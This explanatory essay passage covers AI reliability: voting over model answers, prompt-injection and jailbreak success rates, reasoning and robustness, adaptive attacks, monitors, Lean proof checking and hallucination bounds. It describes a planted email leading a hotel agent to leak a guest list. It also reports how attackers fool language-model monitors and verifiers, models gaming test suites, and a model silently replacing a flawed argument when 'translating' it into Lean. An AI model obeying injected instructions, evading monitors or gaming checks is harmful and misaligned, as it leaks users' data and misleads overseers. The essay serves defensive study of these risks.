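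For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. To see why a lead is so effective, suppose that a vote is right with probability *p* and that only one wrong answer is possible. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* votes ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than the swapped one by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. This is true of every such pair, so

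probability that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

If each vote is 99% accurate, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 99. The table shows the results for the full puzzle if errors are independent.

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0% |
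| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote takes about one more request per move and reduces the expected number of errors by a factor of about 99. This matches the rule for randomised algorithms that reducing the error probability to δ takes O(log(1/δ)) repetitions. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves in the puzzle.

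Splitting the task into small requests keeps the cost of voting low. If one request covers many moves, two samples count as the same vote only when every move matches. At 99% accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much with requests of 100 moves as with single-move requests, and about 23,000 times as much with requests of 1,000 moves.

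GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than in the table, making roughly one error in 1,000 on answers of normal length. A lead of three votes therefore gave an estimated 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and the system solved it without an error. One perfect run can't confirm that estimate, but the voting records support it, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third round, as expected from the theory.

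### What the million-step result depends on

The calculation works only under certain conditions:

- Someone must know how to divide the task into small steps. In this experiment, the researchers also gave the model the strategy for choosing each move.
- Each request must contain everything the model needs for that step.
- The system must be able to tell when two answers are the same. Here it required an exact match.
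- The right answer must be more likely than any single wrong answer at every step, including the hardest.
- Errors must vary between votes, so that wrong votes rarely pile up on the same answer.

The last two conditions came closest to failing. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves, but this happened much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one answer in ten was wrong. Nobody had asked for longer answers, so the length here does seem to have been a sign of confusion.

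One move, number 10,241, took 18 votes to decide. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. It chose the same illegal move both times but wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted the answers as different. If their votes had been combined, the right answer would have needed more votes to win, or might have lost. If the model had usually got even one move wrong, the whole solution would have failed.

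Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure reliably, and left finding the procedure for later work. In a preliminary experiment, they had GPT-4.1 mini decide how to divide multiplication problems into smaller ones, and vote on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

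Each step of a multiplication has a definite right answer. But to write the hotel's date function, the model has to decide whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March, and dividing the work into smaller steps doesn't supply that information.

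## What changes when an adversary chooses the input?

Developers who expect attacks need to know a model's worst-case error as well as its average. If the model gets 2% of ordinary requests wrong, an attacker can send requests only from that 2%. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, one move in a million took 18 votes to decide, even though nobody picked the positions to make the model fail. An adversary who could choose the positions would send more positions that were as hard to decide.

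Voting over repeated runs of a randomised algorithm still works against an attacker who can't predict its random choices, because the algorithm's guarantee covers every input. There is no such guarantee for voting over a language model's answers.

Attackers can also target the verifier. A verifier that accepts 20% of ordinary wrong functions may accept every wrong function an attacker submits, because the attacker can search for ones that pass. If the verifier is a language model, a misleading comment in the code may fool both it and the model it checks. The attacker creates correlated errors on purpose this way. Asking the verifier for more verdicts won't help if the comment fools it most of the time.

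### Attackers can repeat too

Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*k*

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Repetition helps attackers more reliably than it helps developers, because an attacker needs only one success and can often see when it has happened. To limit an attacker's chance of success to 1% over 5,000 attempts, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 1.5 million test attempts with no successful attack.

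The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The last column shows what would happen if every attempt were independent and had the same 4.7% chance of success, although real attempts are not fully independent.

| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
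| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly, probably because some targets are much harder to attack than others, just as some problems are much harder to solve by repeated sampling. An attacker with a hundred attempts still succeeds more than half the time.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection the user is usually honest and someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. For example, a hotel's AI agent might open an email from a supplier and find an instruction to send the guest list to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though the hotel had given it.

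Anthropic described this risk in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document that reports the developer's tests of the model. The risk is greatest when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf. One malicious web page can affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, and 5,000 attempts may mean 5,000 agents reading the same page once each. If they all run the same model, their errors are likely to be correlated, so the page may work on almost all of them or almost none.

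The right response to prompt injection is also usually easier to define. The agent should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the user's task. With a suspected jailbreak, people may disagree about whether the model should have answered.

### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects a model from adversarial attacks. They varied how long two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

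In the main tests, each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked section that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker controlled only that section and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. These goals made it easy to check whether an attack had worked. The researchers also varied the attacker's resources, including the amount of text, the number of attempts (up to 25) and, for an attacker with access to the model's internals, the amount of optimisation.

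Attackers with more resources generally succeeded more often. But for any fixed amount of attacker text, the success rate on the mathematics problems fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a separate test with instructions planted in web pages, the success rate reached zero in most settings. On some tasks the rate rose before it fell, perhaps because a model needs a minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

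Longer reasoning also helped against attackers with access to the model's internals on nearly every task, but a strong enough attack of this kind still worked well at every level of reasoning the researchers tested. They didn't estimate how much extra reasoning each further nine of protection (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) would take, so the results don't show that the amount needed grows only logarithmically, as computation does for randomised algorithms.

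For harmful requests, longer reasoning made the models more robust to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but an automated attacker that could adapt to the models' answers succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. Much of the requested information also had harmless uses, so the grader could count an answer as a successful attack even if the model's own policy allowed it.

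### Forty people against o1-preview

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort. The red-teamers didn't know which level they were facing. They continued until they had found 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Reasoning effort | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
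|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

An average of 11.0 attempts means that about 9% of attempts succeeded, and an average of 22.6 means about 4%, so the highest effort roughly halved the attackers' success rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 attempts at the lowest effort for a 99% chance of success, and about 100 at the highest. That is a useful improvement, but a patient person could still make 100 attempts in a day or two.

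With only 20 successes per level, chance alone could easily move each average by a fifth. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the three middle levels differ, though the gap between the lowest and highest levels is probably real.

### A clear rule and compliance with it

Zaremba and colleagues compare a model's specification to the law, and the model to a judge who applies it. Their experiments tested the model, mostly on cases where the specification was clear. Longer reasoning made the model more reliable, but it can't fix a vague specification.

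Suppose a hotel tells its agent never to send the guest list outside the company. An agent that reasons for longer has more chances to detect that following a supplier's email would break this rule. If the hotel only tells the agent to be careful with guests' information, longer reasoning may not settle whether the agent can give a travel agency a guest's arrival time. The hotel has to specify that, just as it has to specify whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March.

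A clear rule is not enough either, because the model must have learned the rule and must distinguish its instructions from the material it is reading. The researchers say their work addresses only whether the model applies a rule it has learned to an unfamiliar case, and doesn't fully solve even that problem.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. One attack made the models reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Developers could watch for this, since unusually short reasoning is easy to detect. At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case. Asking for more reasoning helped on average, but some of the extra reasoning was unproductive.

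### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 openly available models, allowing between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When they judged only the final answer, their results were similar to those of Zaremba and colleagues. One model, QwQ-32B, resisted about 35% of prompt injections with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

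The result reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the answer. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained something it shouldn't, such as a secret key. By this measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% when its reasoning was shortest to below 20% when it was longest.

A simple calculation shows why length matters here. If each token has a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that it happens somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

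1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The formula is the same as for repeated attacks, with each token counted as one attempt.

The two measures define failure differently, so this doesn't contradict the earlier study. Wu and colleagues point out that exposed reasoning matters less for prompt injection, where the attacker usually wants to change what the agent finally does. It matters much more if the attacker wants a secret or harmful instructions and can read them in the reasoning.

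Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove all the risk, because some agents use tools while they reason. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance to unsafe tool use fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers may also get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people succeeded at least ten times with each of two OpenAI models, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

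### Reasoning may help robust models more

Longer reasoning helped much less with models that take images as input. In the experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, tiny changes to images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest effort shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that a model has to understand an altered input fairly well before it can reason about it. On this hypothesis, extra reasoning helps most when the model's training data included inputs similar to the attack.

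Researchers tested step-by-step reasoning on related models with different amounts of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to cause errors. Asking for this reasoning raised accuracy on altered images from 62% to 73% for the model with the most adversarial training. For the model with none, accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5%, which didn't meet the researchers' strict standard for a statistically reliable gain. Reasoning seems to help both models, but to different degrees.

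Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model with the most adversarial training was right on 62% of the unaltered images, compared with 69.5% for the model with none.

Anthropic's 2026 figures suggest that the effect of reasoning also depends on the task. The table shows the share of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

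| Model and task | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, computer use | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.41% | 0.56% |

These tests only turned extended reasoning on or off, so they can't show what happens as effort gradually increases. But in two of the four rows, attacks succeeded more often with extended reasoning. A developer shouldn't assume that longer reasoning will protect a particular agent until they have tested that agent.

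### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A defence can block every known attack and still fail against someone who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Training on more attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and a small Qwen model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable.

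The worst attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few attacks. Counting each rewording separately exaggerates the collection's variety, just as counting a thousand rewordings of a hundred requests as separate tests exaggerates how much a developer has tested.

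The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack, and trained agents to check that each action served the user's request. Published attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could adapt over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The two figures measure different things, but the first alone understates what a persistent attacker can do.

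### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

A prompt-injection rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic's July system card includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks chosen from a public competition because they worked on several models.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
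| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic reported these comparisons itself. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security.

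Gray Swan has since published its own comparison. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an openly available model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A hotel that chose its agent's model without checking these figures could therefore face a risk about 40 times higher than necessary.

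Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adapt. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning:

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

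The success rates per attempt for coding and computer use are almost identical, but they don't show how the risks differ. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. In coding, the successes were spread over about a third of the scenarios.

VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. The same model had no failures in 200 attempts at coding tasks, but in July attackers broke at least 23 of 40 coding scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attackers may have improved, so a perfect score in one test may not hold in the next.

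No attack succeeded in the web-browsing scenarios, mostly because of the safeguards, which also cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. One safeguard checks what the agent reads and another checks what it is about to do, so an attack has to get past both. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios. This bound covers attackers like the ones Anthropic used, with ten attempts each, and a more capable or more patient attacker might do better.

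### Can prompt injection be fully solved?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. SuperAlign, a second-hand source, attributes a similar warning to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the grounds that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions. A language model receives both a supplier's email and the hotel's request as text, and nothing in that text guarantees that the model will follow only the hotel's request.

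Anthropic's later results don't refute these warnings, because a very low measured rate is not a guarantee. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% attack success rate against the company's browser defences as still a meaningful risk. If a million agents each faced one such attack, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 successful attacks.

### Why detection may work better than refusal

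If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to catch attackers before they succeed. Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection is more important than prevention for truly dangerous uses. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who said that alarms protect houses from burglars better than locks do. An attacker can fail thousands of times against a model that can only refuse and needs to succeed only once, but if a monitor is watching, the attacker also has to escape notice on every query.

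Suppose the monitor flags each attempt with probability *d*, and a flag stops the attacker for good. An attempt that escapes the monitor works with probability *p*. Each attempt can therefore end the attack in two ways, with a flag (probability *d*) or with an unnoticed success (probability (1 − *d*) × *p*). Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds unnoticed is

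(1 − *d*) × *p* / (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*)

With *p* at 0.1%, as before, the results are:

| Chance of a flag on each attempt | Chance that the attacker succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|
| No monitor, 5,000 attempts | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

A monitor that misses 99% of attempts would still stop about nine in ten attackers if each had to make many attempts. Repetition usually helps an attacker, but here it works against them because each attempt is another chance to get caught.

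The calculation holds only if a flag stops an attacker permanently. Someone who could open 25 new accounts would raise their chance of success from 9% to about 91%. An attacker could also practise on an unmonitored private copy of an openly available model and use only the best attack on the real target. With prompt injection, the flag may identify a malicious web page but not its author. If the first attempt works, detecting it afterwards won't retrieve a guest list that the agent has already sent.

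Barak argues that a monitor can act on weaker evidence than a filter, because a flag can lead to an investigation without interrupting the user. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, an agent protected by a filter that blocks everything suspicious completed only about 16% of its users' tasks. But investigations cost money. If a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand honest requests, a service with a million requests a day will have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms daily.

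The monitor may also be a language model, which an attacker can try to fool too. Barak says monitors must resist attacks and may need more inference-time compute than the model they watch. He also acknowledges a conflict with privacy, since a system that examines every query for signs of an attack could also help a government watch its citizens.

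## Where can errors be ruled out, and must some remain?

By Bayes' rule, the error rate among accepted outputs is zero only if the checker never accepts a wrong output. Monitors can miss attacks, and test suites can pass faulty functions. A proof checker comes much closer to meeting this condition, but it can only check a claim that someone has written in a formal language, and that claim may differ from what the person wanted.

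### How a proof checker works

In the proof checker Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules.

Suppose a proof about the date function uses the rule that if day *x* is no later than day *y*, then the later of the two is *y*. To apply the rule with 10 March as *x* and 5 March as *y*, the writer would first have to prove that 10 March is no later than 5 March. No such proof exists, so the kernel rejects the step, however convincing the accompanying explanation is.

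Proofs in ordinary language lack the protection of a proof-checking kernel. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites BrokenMath, a test that gave models corrupted versions of theorems. Even the strongest model "proved" the corrupted statement about 29% of the time. A sound kernel would reject all of these proofs if the statements were false.

This also makes Lean useful for training. A model can learn to write wrong programs that pass a test suite, which makes the suite less useful, but it can't learn to write invalid proofs that pass Lean's checks if no such proofs exist. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned from about 80 million formal statements, and only proofs that the kernel accepted counted. Koren reports that AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

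The kernel could still have a bug. It is small enough for experts to study closely, and a second, separately written checker can go through the same proof, but neither precaution guarantees that every bug will be caught. A rare bug matters more when a model searches for anything the kernel will accept. The logical rules could also, in principle, contradict one another, though mathematicians have good reason to think they don't.

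More ordinary gaps are easier to find. A writer can put the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add an unproved assumption as an axiom. The command `native_decide` accepts the result of running compiled code, so the compiler has to be right as well. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which lets a reader look for these gaps without following the proof.

### A true property that is too weak

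To verify the date function, a programmer has to state what it should do. They might start by requiring that the output ranges be in date order and that no two overlap. The function the hotel wants meets this requirement, but so does the faulty function that always keeps the second end date. Given 1–10 March and 2–5 March, the faulty function returns 1–5 March, a single range that overlaps nothing. Lean would accept a valid proof that the faulty function meets the requirement for every possible input.

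The programmer can add a second property, that a day is in an output range exactly when it is in an input range. This rules out the faulty function, because 6 March is in the input but not in its output. A third property, that at least one free day separates each output range from the next, requires the function to merge touching ranges.

| Function | First property only | First two | All three |
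|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | provable | false | false |
| Always keeps the second end date | provable | false | false |
| Leaves touching ranges apart | provable | provable | false |
| Merges touching ranges | provable | provable | provable |

Together, the three properties determine the output, because there is only one way to divide a set of days into runs with gaps between them. A proof of all three covers every list of date ranges, including any an attacker might choose, which no number of passed tests could establish.

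The proof still assumes the dates are correct. If another part of the program has misread 03/04 as 4 March, the booking will be wrong even though the proof is valid. But the hotel now has to check only three sentences and how dates enter the program, which is much easier than checking every line of code.

Mathematicians make similar mistakes when they translate statements into Lean. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* describes a shared collection of conjectures written in Lean, and its maintainers ask contributors to fix any that don't match the originals.

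### How often models write verified programs and proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of automated proof search, 44% in Verus, a tool for checking Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, and newer models would probably do better. These failures are less harmful than ordinary coding errors because the programmer knows when a model hasn't found a proof and gets no verified program.

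On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the largest recent collection of model-written proofs. The model used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation per result. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something publishable for about 9% of the problems.

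OpenAI released Lean proofs for many of the results and warned that some of those without Lean proofs could contain errors. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. On the same assumption, the model produced a machine-checked result on about 4% of the problems.

The warning proved right within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

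Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only the serious errors that people found and OpenAI couldn't quickly repair. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The share of proofs that have been checked may be far lower in some fields than it is overall. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found that seven seemed notable and only one had a Lean proof.

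### When the checked proof is not the written one

A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 the expression is 1, but the factorisation gives −1.

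When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra replaced the incorrect factorisation with the correct one, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound. Having a model revise its output until Lean accepts it favours replacing a bad argument, because a faithful translation would never pass.

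The same mismatch occurs in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper requires four more derivatives of a function than the output has, but the Lean version requires five, which makes it weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof can't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

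Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem may therefore be correct. But a mathematician who uses an intermediate estimate from the paper needs that estimate to be correct too, and Lean checked a different one.

### Voting that protects against small changes

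Like proof checkers, randomised smoothing provides guarantees. It is a form of voting that protects a classifier against an attacker who makes only small changes to the input.

Suppose a program sorts photographs into categories. A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers, and an attacker may be able to change those numbers slightly so that the program mistakes a cat for a dog. With randomised smoothing, the developer makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each copy, runs the program on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

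Let *p*A be the probability that the program gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*B the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than this radius can alter the winning answer:

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Φ⁻¹ takes a share of the area under a bell curve and returns the point below which that share lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

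The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar photographs overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance *r*, the probability of the winning answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *r*/σ), whatever program the developer uses. The runner-up's probability can't rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*B) + *r*/σ). Setting these two limits equal and solving for *r* gives the radius.

With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one number by almost 0.64 without affecting the vote. If the attacker instead changed all 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph equally, each could change by only about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

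The developer has to estimate *p*A by sampling. Suppose that all *n* noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, *p*A is then at least 0.001^(1/*n*), which gives these radii for σ = 0.5:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on *p*A | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

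More computation when the program is used strengthens the guarantee, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Adding more noise can also extend the radius, as long as the program still recognises the noisier photographs.

The guarantee doesn't cover rotating the photograph, cropping it or putting a large sticker on the cat if the change to the numbers exceeds the radius. As with other votes, the most common answer can be wrong, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and the guarantee then protects the wrong answer. Researchers have adapted the method to text, where the guarantee typically covers a limited number of changed words. An attacker who can add a whole paragraph to a supplier's email may easily exceed that limit.

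### Do language models have to make errors?

Some theoretical results seem to show that errors are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate a model's errors to an apparently easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and the other half are errors picked at random. A developer can use any language model to take this test by labelling a statement valid if the model's probability of producing it exceeds a threshold, set at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is

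error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − correction terms

The model makes a mistake on the test when it produces an error too readily, with a probability above the threshold, or a valid statement too rarely, with a probability below it. If the model's probabilities match the training source overall, most of the probability missing from valid statements goes to errors, because errors far outnumber valid statements.

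The correction terms are small if errors outnumber valid statements and the model gives about the right total probability to statements above the threshold. If the error rate on the test is 10% and the corrections add up to one percentage point, the model makes errors in at least 19% of the statements it generates.

A model can make errors even if its training data contain none. For example, no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

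These figures don't set a minimum error rate for every useful system. Later training can change the model's probabilities, and a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could look up a fixed list of facts, use a calculator for arithmetic and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors if the list and the calculator were right.

Such results also depend on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that could appear in the source of the training documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacked, so a minimum hallucination rate is not a minimum rate of false statements.

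### What abstention costs

Many tests discourage abstention, or declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

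At *t* = 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 90%.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It is right 99% of the time on 800 of them and half the time on the other 200. If it answers everything, it makes about 108 errors, a rate of 10.8%. If it can recognise the 200 hard questions and abstains on them, it makes about eight errors in 800 answers, or 1%, but withholds about 100 right answers.

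Abstention works only if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the agents' confidence often didn't. For example, a model that confidently reads 03/04 as 4 March won't abstain, even if the date means 3 April.

### A program that an accurate system can't judge

A system that avoids all errors by abstaining also faces a theoretical limit. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2025; FORC 2026), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know"; trusted if people assume it is accurate; and human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

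Take the task of deciding whether a program always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which we can call G, from the system itself. G receives another program P and a record of the system's working, then does the following:

- If the record shows the system correctly following its own steps and concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on the same input and returns something different from P's output.
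- Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only after the system has correctly concluded that P finishes. Suppose the system concludes that G always finishes. Someone could then give G a copy of itself and the record of that conclusion, and G would have to return something different from its own output on the same input, which is impossible. So an accurate system can never conclude that G always finishes, although anyone who trusts the system can prove it.

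Retraining the system to recognise G doesn't remove the problem, because the new system has its own G. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are always within 0.25 of the truth, it must abstain on some program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time.

The theorem sets no minimum error rate. A system that always says "don't know" is perfectly accurate by this definition, and a much more useful one might abstain only on strange programs such as G. The researchers acknowledge that the result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. It is easy to prove that the date function terminates, since it sorts a list and goes through it once. The human proof also depends on trusting that the system is accurate, and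 if it isn't, G may run forever.

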